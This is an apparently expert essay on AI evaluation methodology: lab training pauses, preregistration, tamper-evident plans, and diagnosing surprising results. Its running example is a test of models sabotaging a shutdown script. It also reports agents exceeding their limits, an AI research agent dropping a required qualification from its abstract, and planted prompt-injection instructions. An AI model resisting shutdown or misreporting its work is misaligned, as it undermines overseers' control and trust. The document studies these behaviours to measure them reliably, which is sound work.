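Anthropic and OpenAI both halted some of their work in the summer of 2026, after agents under test acted outside their intended limits. In early August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI also describes a two-week pause in the training that prepared its latest models for deployment, and says it put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on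 hold until 28 August.

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after further incidents. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

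The pause in early August came closest to following a rule known beforehand. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, had already defined the critical level and called for safeguards during development once a model reached it. The other halts look like decisions the companies made in response to events. Neither company appears to have published in advance which event would stop training, how long the pause would last or who would approve the restart.

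A company that meets a danger it did not foresee should still stop, even without a rule. The lack of a rule matters more when it decides whether to restart. Restarting "when we are confident" leaves the decision to the organisation that loses money for every day it waits. By contrast, a medical sponsor that wants to continue against its committee's advice has to overrule outsiders who have seen the data. Decisions to release or withhold a finished model raise the same problem of who decides.

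#### Using the data after a halt

A safety halt also distorts the estimated rate of misbehavior, because the experiment ends as soon as the model misbehaves. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs and the team stops at the first instance, dividing one by the number of runs gives an average estimate of 4.7%. An e-value avoids false alarms caused by this kind of stopping, since its guarantee does not depend on why the team stopped. The plan can therefore name an e-value as the fallback analysis for any experiment that a halt cuts short.

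If the team restarts with a new safeguard, it is testing a changed environment. It should count the new runs separately, unless a check like Xu and Chen's shows that the change did not affect the behaviour it is measuring.

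## Freezing the plan and proving that it came first

A team freezes its plan by fixing the text and giving it a date that outsiders can check. Once results arrive, the team can still change anything the plan left out, and an experiment on a language model involves more choices than most teams write down.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) illustrates this with anchoring, people's tendency to let a number they have just seen pull their next estimate towards it. To test whether language models do the same, Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 defensible versions of one experiment. In some versions the models moved away from the anchor, in some they ignored it, and in some they followed it more strongly than people usually do. A researcher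 who picked the version after seeing the results could report any of these.

### What the plan must contain

Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments of this kind. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) gives a similar one for studies in which a language model labels data. (*P-hacking* means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.) The table combines the requirements of both templates with the decision rules from earlier sections. The examples for the shutdown test are illustrative.

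| Part of the plan | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, endpoint and dates of access; for downloadable models, a fingerprint of the file and its numerical precision | A dated version of o4-mini, called between 1 and 5 December |
| Prompts | The full text, including system prompt and examples | Both versions of the shutdown warning, word for word |
| Settings | Temperature, seeds, answer length, time limits, retries | Default temperature, one retry after a server error |
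| Scaffold and tools | Code version, tools, memory, number of simultaneous requests | A named commit of Palisade's public code |
| Scorer | Scoring code; for a judge model, its version, its prompt and what happens when judges disagree | A script that checks whether the shutdown file still works |
| Primary outcome | A formula, with a definition of a valid output | Runs with sabotage divided by valid runs |
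| Triggers and verdicts | Thresholds, actions and who decides | Investigate outside the 95% prediction interval |
| Stopping and void rules | Number of runs, technical grounds for exclusion, spending limit | 1,000 runs; void if the machine never started |
| Analysis code | A script that already runs on invented data | One command that prints the verdict |
| Pilot history | Prompts and models tried, and what they showed | Four wordings tried on two models |

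The plan needs to state the exact model version and the dates of access, because a provider can change how a model behaves without renaming it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026), a study of whether models can reason about invented laws of physics, used a program that compared the model identifier returned with each answer against the registered one and stopped if they differed. This check catches a swapped model, but not the instability behind an unchanged name that Zhu and Zhang measured.

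Teams may be tempted to leave out the pilot history. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tries fifteen prompts before registering one. This can be good development work, but the researcher may have kept the fifteenth prompt because it produced the expected pattern, and readers can only take that into account if they know about the other fourteen.

A team that wants to claim a result holds across several models or prompts has to list them all beforehand and report them all. A result that holds in three models out of three is much stronger evidence than one that holds in three out of six when the other three go unreported. A plan may also allow the design to change in response to the data, as long as it includes the rule for making the change. In another of Vaccaro's examples, the researchers switch to harder questions from a backup set if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

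#### Published protocols

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, includes registration in a six-phase protocol for a whole evaluation project: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators submit the plan to a time-stamped repository at the end of the third phase. At the end of the sixth, they add a final report that explains any deviations. Carro and colleagues describe the plan as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered", and evaluators can return to an earlier phase if they need to.

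The order of the phases makes decision rules somewhat harder to set. Pilots come in the fourth phase, after registration, but a team needs a pilot to measure the noise floor before it can choose a sensible threshold. It can register the design first and the thresholds after the pilot. In the fifth phase, evaluators start by looking at the data, when they "identify unexpected patterns and adjust the analysis plan". Any analysis they adjust at that point is exploratory. Evaluators also inspect unusual results, but the outline gives no threshold for "unusual", so a team has to set its own.

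NIST released draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. The practices are voluntary, and the announcement does not mention preregistration. In July, a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of national AI institutes, still linked to the initial public draft.

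### Ways to prove the date

A team can prove the date of its plan in several ways, and each leaves something unproven:

| Method | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry | An outside service received this text on this date | That the team filed no other plans, if it can keep them private |
| Public code commit | The order of changes, for anyone who kept a copy | The date, which comes from the author's own computer |
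| Cryptographic hash | The file has not changed since someone computed the hash | When that was, unless the hash appeared somewhere with a reliable date |
| Third party who holds the plan | That person received it by this date, and how many other plans came with it | Much at all, if readers doubt the person's independence |

A team that can keep its registrations private could file many plans and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted, a popular registry, flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and that OSF, another registry, makes registrations public after an embargo.

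A *cryptographic hash* is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, gives 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second file with the same hash. A team can therefore post the hash publicly on the day it freezes the plan and reveal the plan months later. The delay is useful in safety research because the prompts may be hazardous, or a developer who saw them could train the model to pass.

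Zhang combines a hash with a code repository. For each set of invented laws, one file contains the predictions, the pass criteria, the full prompts and the judging scripts. Under one of its rules, if the two judge models disagree on more than 25% of the answers, a human must settle the disputed ones before the results come out. Zhang wrote the hash of the file's content into its header and marked that version with a tag. At every commit, software recomputes the hash and rejects the commit if the new hash does not match the one in the header. Zhang never edits a registered file. If a flaw turns up after the experiments, Zhang puts the correction in a new version with its own tag and hash, and must flag the change when reporting any results under that version.

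Zhang calls this "irreversible", which is a little too strong. The check will stop an accidental edit, such as a colleague tidying up a criterion, but not an author who changes the text and the header together, because the two will match again. The repository's history would show such a change, as Zhang points out, but owners can rewrite that history, so someone else needs a copy. Posting the hash in a public registry on the first day would mostly solve this problem with almost no effort.

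Someone also has to compare the finished paper with the plan. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), AI agents chose their own research questions, ran the studies and wrote the papers. Before seeing any results, one agent set a rule for when it would have to qualify its main claim. Its control tests then produced changes as large as the real data did, but its draft abstract made the claim without the qualification. A second AI agent caught the omission when it reviewed the draft against the dated records.

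### Running first and registering afterwards

None of these methods can show whether the team ran the experiment before registering it, which is the main weakness of preregistration with language models. A researcher can try fifty prompts on Monday, register the best one on Tuesday and run the registered study on Wednesday, and all the recorded dates will be correct.

Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubted in 2023 that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". Vaccaro replies that constraints are more necessary when experiments are cheap, because researchers can search through more versions and readers cannot see the search. Horton and colleagues' objection would also apply to reviews that pool published studies, since researchers can redo them at almost no cost, yet registering such reviews is now widely endorsed.

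That reply explains why a constraint would be useful, but not how registration can supply one. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to confirm that data collection has not begun and to disclose any pilots they have run. This probably helps honest researchers notice when they are drifting from their plan and makes lying riskier, but it cannot detect a lie, as Vaccaro more or less concedes.

### Registering for the next model

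Thomas and colleagues propose registering a study of a model that nobody can use yet. The researcher develops the prompts and the analysis on current models, then registers them with a rule for which future models are eligible. When the first eligible model comes out, the researcher runs the registered analysis on it.

The rule must be precise enough for a stranger to apply it to any new release. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families and setting limits on criteria such as price or benchmark scores. The plan also needs a condition for abandoning a model and moving on to the next. In their own study, they would abandon a model if more than half of its outputs were invalid, a condition that does not depend on which answer the model gives.

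#### The test on 20 models

To test the protocol, Thomas and colleagues played the part of a dishonest researcher in two tasks where they knew the right answer:

- A model sorted 100 peer reviews into human-written and AI-written. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so they took the true share of AI-written reviews to be zero. The manipulation succeeded if the model labelled at least 3% as AI-written.
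- A model read 100 pairs of food diaries, each covering two consecutive days, and judged which day had fewer calories. In truth the second day was lower about half the time. The manipulation succeeded if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

They tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four providers. Some prompts hinted at the desired answer or included worked examples. Other configurations changed the temperature or put ten items into one request. In 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%), a configuration that succeeded on one model failed on the next model released.

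These percentages should be compared with a baseline, because a configuration picked at random would usually fail too. In the published results, about 12% of valid combinations of model and configuration reached the threshold for the reviews, and 24% did for the diaries. Configurations that had worked on one model worked on the next 26% of the time for the reviews and 27% for the diaries. So choosing a configuration that had just worked roughly doubled the researcher's chances with the reviews, but gave almost no advantage with the diaries.

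Many of the successes with the diaries were probably luck. A model guessing at random would choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs almost a third of the time. The protocol is good at removing lucky results, because luck does not carry over to the next model. It offers less protection against a prompt that pushes most models in the same direction. The prompt with worked examples, for instance, carried over in five of eight cases with the diaries.

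Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model, GPT-5.4, six were blocked on Grok 4.20. This is encouraging, but with seven cases the 95% interval for the share blocked runs from about 49% to 97%. The registration did not list GPT-5.4 among the pilot models, although that model had been out for almost three weeks. Using GPT-5.4 as the starting point did not make the result look better, since starting from GPT-5.3 would have given five blocked out of five.

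They checked several ways around the protocol. A researcher who registers the configuration with the highest rate on the latest model, or the one that has worked most often so far, fails at least 60% of the time. If only one provider's models are eligible, at least half of the manipulations fail, though the numbers are small. Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not be enough to prevent manipulation, because four of the six models released after the registration could be manipulated with at least one of the 11 configurations.

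The protocol did not seem to hide real effects. Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. A test on the next model then confirmed the effect about as often as a repeat on the same model did.

#### What the protocol costs

Between August 2025 and May 2026, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next of these models. Waiting is a minor drawback for most research, but a much larger one when the question concerns one particular model.

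The two tasks use the model as a measuring instrument, so the choice of model should not matter much. But in most safety experiments, the model is what the team wants to study. If the claim is that o4-mini resists shutdown in 23% of runs, a test on its successor can neither confirm nor refute it. A lower rate might mean that the original researchers had searched for a prompt that worked, or that the new model behaves differently. The protocol suits broader claims, such as that newly released models still resist shutdown.

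A developer also cannot use the protocol to decide whether to release a model, because the developer has to test that model and cannot delay the decision until the next one. The protocol does not constrain developers when they test their own models, because they can run those models before release.

A team that studies one model can still apply the idea to other parts of the experiment. It could register the next released model as the judge that scores its transcripts. It could also register a method that uses a number nobody knows yet, such as next week's lottery result, to draw new scenarios. The team might have rehearsed on similar scenarios, but it could not have picked the ones that happened to give the answer it wanted. Like the next-model protocol, this method would not rule out a prompt that biases the model in every scenario.

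### Changing a frozen plan

A frozen plan may still need to change, for example because a provider retires the model or the scorer fails on a common form of answer. The team can then make an *amendment*, a dated change recorded before the runs it governs. How much protection the plan still offers depends on what the team knew when it made the change.

If the team changes the plan before any results exist, or before anyone involved in the change has seen them, it cannot have chosen the change to favour a result, and the analysis remains confirmatory. A team can keep this option open after the runs begin by having its software hide the scores until data collection ends. Until then, the team would see only how many runs had finished and how many were invalid, with all conditions counted together.

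An amendment is harder to trust when it is made after someone has seen results. This happened in Fujimura's study of research agents, although the plan was otherwise strict. After a pilot run, Fujimura froze the system and registered a hash of every file, the settings, and a rule that every run that started would be reported. Five runs would count, excluding the pilot. After seeing the results of the first three, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot as one of the five and cancelled the last run. Fujimura's reason was that the pilot had used identical instructions, models and settings, which Fujimura checked by comparing the files.

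This was a reasonable argument, but the swap replaced a run whose outcome was unknown with one that had already succeeded. The main result was that all five runs produced a finished paper. If a run had a 10% chance of failing, the swap removed a 10% chance of getting four out of five instead. It probably did not make the papers look better, since the pilot's main finding was negative and one of the two external AI reviewers gave its paper the lowest average score of the five. Because the pilot had already run, counting it was strictly a deviation, not an amendment, and Fujimura reports it as a deviation. Readers can therefore leave the pilot out and count four finished papers from four runs.

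After seeing one external reviewer's scores for plain-text versions of the papers, Fujimura also decided to treat reviews of the PDFs as the main result. Fujimura reports both sets, and that reviewer's average was 5.4 out of 10 in each, so readers can see that the choice made little difference. Reporting results under both the old and new rules is sensible whenever a team changes a plan after seeing data.

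For each change, the team should record the date, the reason, which runs had finished and who had seen their results. The old version should stay in place, as it does in Zhang's repository, and still apply to the runs made under it. If the change affects a central rule, such as the primary outcome or the threshold for a verdict, disclosing it may not be enough to make the result convincing, but the team can usually freeze the new plan and collect new runs under it.

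## Diagnosing the surprise: environment or genuine effect

Suppose a team found last year that a model resisted shutdown in 30% of runs. This year the team tests the model's successor with an updated scaffold. It expects roughly the same rate but finds 12%, a large enough difference to trigger its pre-registered decision rule. The new model may resist shutdown less, the new scaffold may have changed what the test measures, or both.

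A team that can look anywhere will tend to stop at the first explanation it likes, so the plan should fix the order of the checks too:

1. Hold the paper's text and preserve the data.
2. Recompute the number from the raw logs.
3. Check that the runs completed and that the scorer marked them correctly.
4. Read a random sample of transcripts.
5. Re-run an *anchor condition*, one whose answer is already known.
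6. List every difference between the old environment and the new one.
7. Swap one factor at a time, and test both models in both environments.

The first four steps need no new runs, so an arithmetic mistake takes an hour to find instead of a week. The later steps also depend on the earlier ones. If the scorer is faulty, all four results from testing two models in two environments will be wrong.

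Preserving the data comes first because the team may not be able to do it later. For the same reason, if the provider is about to retire the old model, the team should re-run it straight away, even though that step normally comes later.

### Steps that need no new runs

Holding the text means nobody edits the hypotheses, results or abstract until the diagnosis ends. Otherwise the team gradually rewrites the draft to fit the 12% while a colleague is still looking for a bug. The team also copies the raw logs, code, settings and software images to a place where the next run cannot overwrite them.

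Diagnosing a surprise is easier if the team has kept good records all along. *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* (Volkov, 2025) describes how Palisade has an outside service record every call to a language model, so that researchers cannot alter the record afterwards. All the data goes into the code repository, and software builds the charts and the paper from it. If a chart shows 13%, anyone on the team can trace the figure back to the scores and then to the original calls. By Volkov's account, someone who attacked one of Palisade's results in a widely read thread withdrew the claim after seeing the data. Such records prove what the model answered, but the researchers may still have asked it the wrong question.

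For the second step, someone who did not write the analysis should recompute the number with new code. *Where Reliability Lives* recomputed every headline number from sealed files and found six wrong figures in the project's own internal reports.

The third step starts with checking whether each run completed validly. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a comparison of models and scaffolds, reports the task score separately from the share of runs that completed validly. In the shutdown example, 300 of the 1,000 new runs might have ended before the shutdown warning appeared. If the scorer counted those runs as "did not resist", the 120 cases of resistance would give a resistance rate of 12%, but the rate among the 700 runs that reached the warning would be 17%.

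Scorers can also misjudge completed runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which scoring faults lowered a model's result. One model lost 16% on a set of software tasks, and another lost 17% on a test of reproducing research. A team can check its scorer by hand-labelling some of the runs that received each verdict.

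### Reading transcripts at random

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and other organisations, includes an example of such a surprise. The researchers ran an agent ten times on each of 40 hacking puzzles, and it scored unexpectedly low. In the transcripts, the agent sometimes declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A keyword search found a few refusals but missed those worded differently, so the researchers had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

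Refusals explain away a low score if the team wants to know whether the agent can solve the puzzles, since an agent may refuse a puzzle it could solve. If the team wants to know whether the agent will help with hacking, the refusals are a genuine result.

The guide allows both random sampling and strategic sampling, such as reading runs that hit an error or scored near a threshold. Strategic sampling helps find what kinds of fault exist. But someone who reads only the runs marked "did not resist" can find only missed cases of resistance, and correcting those can only raise the resistance rate. The team should therefore read and count a random sample first.

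The sample of transcripts can be small, because a scoring fault that explains an 18-point gap by itself must have changed the verdict in at least 18% of runs. If a fault affects a share *f* of runs, the chance that *n* random transcripts include at least one affected run is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When *f* is 18%, 15 transcripts give a 95% chance. With 30 transcripts, the chance is 96% even if the fault affects only 10% of runs.

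The new transcripts are best mixed with transcripts from the old test, with the labels removed. Dubois and colleagues recommend that human raters not know which results the researcher expects. The old transcripts also provide a base rate. Researchers can't attribute a surprising result to frequent tool errors in the new transcripts until they have checked how common those errors are in the old ones.

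Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example of how a missing base rate can mislead. They used a large collection of runs in which attackers had planted harmful instructions for AI agents, and asked where the instructions that led to unsafe actions had come from. In 84.9% of cases, the instructions had arrived in a response from an online service. However, 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the instructions that way, so the 84.9% figure is little evidence that this channel is especially dangerous.

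Reading recorded runs can therefore suggest causes but cannot confirm them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that most methods for explaining agent failures infer the cause from such records. To learn whether changing the suspected factor would have changed the outcome, the team has to change it and run the experiment again.

### Anchor conditions

An anchor distinguishes a change in how the test works from a real difference in the new result. For the shutdown test, the simplest anchors are two scripted agents, one that always disables the shutdown and one that never does. The scorer should report 100% for the first and 0% for the second. These anchors check the tools and the scorer but not the model's endpoint. Checking the endpoint too requires a model with a known rate, such as the old model in the old environment.

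An anchor can fail by chance, so it needs a tolerance. If the old model's true rate is still 30% and each test has 1,000 runs, two readings will fall within about 4 points of each other 95% of the time. A new reading between 26% and 34% would therefore pass. If the old model now scores 20% in the supposedly identical environment, either the team has not rebuilt that environment correctly or the provider has changed the model. The team should find out which before investigating the successor.

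*Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, used an anchor of this kind. The researchers had changed three things in their system at once after a pilot, so they ran a further experiment to separate the effects. One condition matched their main study and scored 0.7344, against 0.7339 originally, which makes the experiment's other results easier to trust. Adding information to the index raised the score by 0.198. The two changes to the prompt had effects of 0.013 and −0.019, neither distinguishable from zero.

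When nothing in the system is random, the team can require an exact match. The first part of *Where Reliability Lives* studied a simulated mining settlement in which a tribunal of simple programs, with no language model, decides who sabotaged the mine. The researchers added switches that degraded the tribunal's evidence. With every switch at its neutral setting, the program had to reproduce the original's behaviour exactly at one chosen random seed. Without this check, a later difference might come from the added code rather than the degraded evidence. With one kind of evidence turned off completely, the program also had to match an earlier version that lacked that evidence.

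A team testing a hosted language model can rarely get an exact match, because identical requests may return different answers. Before comparing an old prompt with a new one, the team can instead run the new code with the old prompt and check that the rate stays within the equivalence margin.

Anchors also go out of date. *The Contagion Tensor* (2026) measures how strongly AI agents influence one another's outputs and compares each condition with a baseline. One of its measures ranged from 0.00 to 15.05 because the baseline depended on the version of the experiment and the researchers had not remeasured it. They now recommend repeating the baseline on the same hardware and with the same seeds whenever a parameter changes.

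### How often an unchanged run differs from itself

Before the team attributes a difference to any change, it needs a *re-execution baseline*, which is how often a run differs from its repeat when nothing has changed. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) calls such a repeat an A/A comparison, by analogy with the A/B tests companies use to compare two versions of a web page.

These baselines can be high. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) cites data in which coding agents attempted the same tasks five times with unchanged settings. For each of three systems, between 13% and 14% of the pairs of runs on the same task ended with different grades. A team that updates its scaffold and sees the grades change on 14% of its tasks therefore has no evidence that the update had an effect.

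*Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) describes an automatic process that accepted a change to a financial research agent if the change raised the pass rate by one percentage point in a single run. This rule ignored variation between runs. Three runs of the unchanged agent passed 54, 56 and 61 of 90 checks. The difference between 54 and 56 is more than two percentage points, so the process could have adopted a change that did nothing.

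In other tests, the totals barely change between sessions. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in another. The agent never solved 83 of the 128 tasks and always solved 10, so only 35 could vary. The estimated standard deviation of a difference between two such sessions was 1.4 points. Because stability differs between tests, each team has to measure its own baseline. It also has to do so at the level of its claim, because many individual verdicts can flip while the overall rate stays the same.

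The baseline can also show that a suspected cause is not to blame, or that a check is too easy to pass. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether they could save an agent's task halfway through, restore the saved copy later and continue as if nothing had happened. They used 24 saved states, replaced the model with a fixed script, and made the agent's tools fail at random in 5% or 20% of calls.

At the lower failure rate, the restored copy behaved differently from the original run in 11 of 24 states, and at the higher rate in 19. Two runs of the original with nothing restored differed about as much, in 13 states at the lower rate and 18 at the higher, so the comparison could not separate a fault in the saving procedure from ordinary chance. The baseline also varied between repeats, with a second measurement at the lower rate giving 10 states instead of 13.

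They then removed the randomness by fixing the seed, the starting value that determines the sequence of "random" numbers a computer draws. Two complete runs with the same seed now agreed in all 24 states, but the restored copies still differed from the original in 9 and 20, so this time the copies were at fault. Each saved file matched the original byte for byte but did not record the run's position in the random sequence, so every copy restarted the sequence from the beginning. Once the copies also restored that position, all 24 states matched the original.

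Five copies restored from the same file agreed with one another every time because they all made the same mistake. A team that compared the copies only with each other would have concluded that the procedure worked. Checking the final grades would also have missed the problem, because the script retried failed calls until they worked and every run ended with the same grade. The experiment used no language model, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp do not know how much such errors would change a model's behaviour.

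### Listing the differences and swapping them

The team should produce the list of differences by comparing saved files with software, because people forget the changes they considered harmless. For the shutdown example, the list might begin like this:

| Factor | Old environment | New environment | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Version 1 | Version 2 | Score the old transcripts with version 2 |
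| Shutdown warning | In the user's message | In the system prompt | Move it back |
| Time limit for tools | 60 seconds | 20 seconds | Restore 60 seconds |
| Scaffold | Spring release | Autumn release | Run the new model in the spring release |
| Endpoint | The developer's own | A reseller's | Send the same scenarios to both |

Comparing source code may not be enough. *Where Reliability Lives* found that two versions of a program could behave differently even when the recorded source version was the same. Two of its later experiments therefore also recorded fingerprints of the compiled program and of the whole software image, and a launch check blocked a run if any of them failed to match.

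The team then changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed. Changing several settings at once shows only their combined effect, as *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) says of its own design. The combined effect is sometimes enough, for instance when the team only needs to know whether the model has changed. To repair the test, the team needs to know which factor is responsible.

Before each swap, the team should write down what it expects to change and what should stay the same, as *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends. A longer time limit might reasonably alter the runs that used to time out. If it also alters runs that finished in five seconds, something other than timeouts is affecting the results.

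A single-factor swap can be very convincing. *Where Reliability Lives* compared two versions of its tribunal that differed only in one rule in the code, which kept track of what a piece of evidence had replaced. Without the rule, the tribunal blamed an innocent party in 44 of 107 sabotage cases. With the rule, it did so in 4. The latest version of the program, which contained many later changes, gave the same verdicts as the version with only the rule added, which ruled out the later changes as a cause.

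With a long list, it may be quicker to swap half the factors at once, then keep halving whichever group changes the rate. If exactly one of eight factors is responsible, three rounds are enough to find it. If the team instead tests all eight separately at the 5% level and none of them matters, there is about a 34% chance that at least one will appear to have an effect. Whichever method the team uses, it should confirm the factor it identifies with fresh runs.

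### The crossed design

To separate the model from the environment as a whole, the team runs each model in each environment. Here are the invented results for the shutdown test, with 1,000 runs per cell and the 95% margin of error in brackets:

| | Old environment | New environment | Fall due to the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% (± 2.8) | 16% (± 2.3) | 14 points |
| New model | 25% (± 2.7) | 12% (± 2.0) | 13 points |
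| Fall due to the model | 5 points | 4 points | |

The surprise was the fall in the rate from 30% to 12%. Changing the environment first lowers the old model's rate from 30% to 16%, and then changing the model lowers the rate to 12%. The environment accounts for 14 points of the 18-point fall, and the model accounts for 4.

The team could also change the model first, which gives 5 points for the model and 13 for the environment. *Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks* (2026), which uses the same design in chemistry, describes the cells as the corners of a square with two routes between opposite corners. Neither route is more correct, so the plan should name one or use their average, which here is 4.5 points for the model and 13.5 for the environment.

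The two routes disagree by one point because of the *interaction*, the amount by which the effect of the environment depends on the model:

interaction = (30 − 16) − (25 − 12) = 1 point

An interaction this small hardly matters, but a large one changes the conclusion. If the four cells had been 30%, 28%, 29% and 12% in the same order, the new environment alone would have lowered the rate by 2 points, the new model alone by 1 point, and the two together by 18. This could happen if the new model fails to follow the new scaffold's tool format. The team should then report that the combination lowers the rate, because it would be pointless to divide the fall between model and environment.

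*Where Reliability Lives* found a large interaction between two kinds of evidence. When physical evidence was complete, the tribunal made 4 false accusations in 102 cases if it could also consult the inhabitants' beliefs, and none if it could not. When there was no legible physical evidence, it made 60 with access to those beliefs and none without. A researcher who tested the effect of consulting beliefs only with complete physical evidence would have thought it minor.

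#### The error of each estimate

The standard error of a difference between two cells is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and the interaction adds up the squared errors of all four. Treating the runs as independent gives these 95% intervals, in percentage points:

| Quantity | Estimate | With 1,000 runs per cell | With 100 runs per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, measured on the old model | 14 | 10.4 to 17.6 | 2.5 to 25.5 |
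| Model, measured in the new environment | 4 | 1.0 to 7.0 | −5.6 to 13.6 |
| Interaction | 1 | −3.9 to 5.9 | −14.6 to 16.6 |

With 100 runs per cell, the team could show that the environment matters but could not tell whether the model had changed. Measuring an interaction takes especially many runs, about 2,000 per cell to detect one of 5 points with 80% power. When a study finds no interaction, the usual reason is that it had too few runs to detect one.

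Using the same scenarios in all four cells normally reduces these errors. The team should also run the cells at the same time, in a mixed order, so that server problems affect them equally. The team must therefore rerun the old model in the old environment rather than copy last year's 30% into the table. The new result for that cell also serves as the anchor.

#### Two ways to overstate the split

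The first is to report a share of the variation as if it were a share of the fall. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of models and scaffolds on medical tasks, uses squared differences to divide the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the scaffold, their interaction and repeated runs. If we apply its formulas to the four rates above and ignore the variation between runs, the environment accounts for 90% of the variation, but only 75% of the fall when the two routes are averaged. Both figures are right, but they differ because squaring increases the larger effect's share.

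The plan should specify which scale to use, because the choice can reverse the interaction. In percentage points, the new environment affects the old model slightly more (14 points against 13). In relative terms, it affects the new model more, removing 52% of its resistance compared with 47% of the old model's.

A split also applies only to the tasks the team tested. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared scaffolds on the same models and found that, for Claude Opus 4.8, the better scaffold depended on the type of work.

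### When the old model or endpoint is gone

If one cell is missing, the team can still follow one of the two routes. Suppose the provider has retired the old model, but the old environment still runs. The team then has last year's 30%, the new model's 25% in the old environment and its 12% in the new one. It can attribute 5 points of the drop to the model and 13 to the environment, but it can't estimate the interaction. The 5-point estimate is also less certain, because the team can't confirm that the old environment, as rebuilt, would still give 30% with the old model.

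A third model can strengthen that link if last year's test included it and it is still available. If it scored 40% last year and scores 40% again in the rebuilt environment, the reconstruction is probably sound.

The third model helps even more if the old environment is also no longer available. If it scores 27% in the new environment, the change of environment lowered its score by 13 points, which would leave about 5 of the 18 points to attribute to the new model. This assumes that the environment affects all models equally, which is hard to defend if they use tools differently. Testing several models this way would at least show how much the environment's effect varies.

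Stored outputs can replace some of what is lost. Scoring last year's transcripts with this year's scorer isolates the effect of the scorer without calling any model. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) does this on a large scale. It takes 1,929 recorded results from a coding agent and retests the agent's saved code changes, three times with normal computing power and three times with very little. It then separates results that varied between the retests from results that were stable but differed from the old record. The retests also had to reproduce some easily overlooked details of the original system, such as deleting the agent's changes to test files before grading.

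In many replications, researchers can't separate the effect of a changed environment from the effect of a changed model. BlueDot and Palisade, for example, found different rates of resistance in models that were both called o4-mini. If OpenAI had changed the served model between the two tests, nobody outside the company could have rerun the earlier version. Without saved copies or a suitable third model, part of such a gap will remain unexplained.

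### What counts as finding the cause

A plausible cause of an unexpected difference should be accepted only if removing the cause removes the difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp admit to breaking this rule. They tried to reproduce six tables from another group's study and had decided that every table must match exactly. Four matched, and the two that didn't were the only ones with intervals computed by repeated random sampling. Pakhomov and Nijkamp concluded that the sampling had no fixed seed and relaxed the criterion for those two tables.

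The sampling did have a fixed seed, so the explanation was wrong even though it fitted the pattern. The differences came from using a version of Python older than the software required, and with a supported version all six tables matched. The differences were about 10⁻¹⁵, too small to change any result, but if they had been larger, the researchers would have excused a real fault. Setting a seed and rerunning the code would have taken ten minutes and exposed the mistake, because the differences would have remained.

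Noise makes the test less clear-cut for rates of behaviour. When a trigger fires by chance, the next set of runs will probably look normal whatever the team does. If o4-mini's true rate is still 23.4% and a re-run of 100 happens to give 14 or fewer cases, the next 100 runs will give a higher figure about 98% of the time. A team that changes the time limit between these re-runs will think it has found the cause. It should instead do fresh runs of the repaired and unrepaired versions side by side. If the time limit was the cause, the difference should disappear in the repaired version and persist in the unrepaired one.

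A cause may also explain only part of a gap. If restoring the old position of the shutdown warning raises the new model's rate from 12% to 18%, the warning's position accounts for 6 points of the gap. The team can report that and keep looking for the cause of the rest, but it cannot conclude that the prompt difference explains the whole gap.

### Deciding beforehand when to stop looking

In guidance issued in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes debugging as continuing throughout a test. It says evaluators should document each problem, decide whether to repeat the affected runs and record their response. They should read transcripts, "particularly transcripts of failed runs or anomalous outputs". To check whether a provider is serving the model in a degraded state, they should compare early results with published scores and investigate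 "substantial discrepancies".

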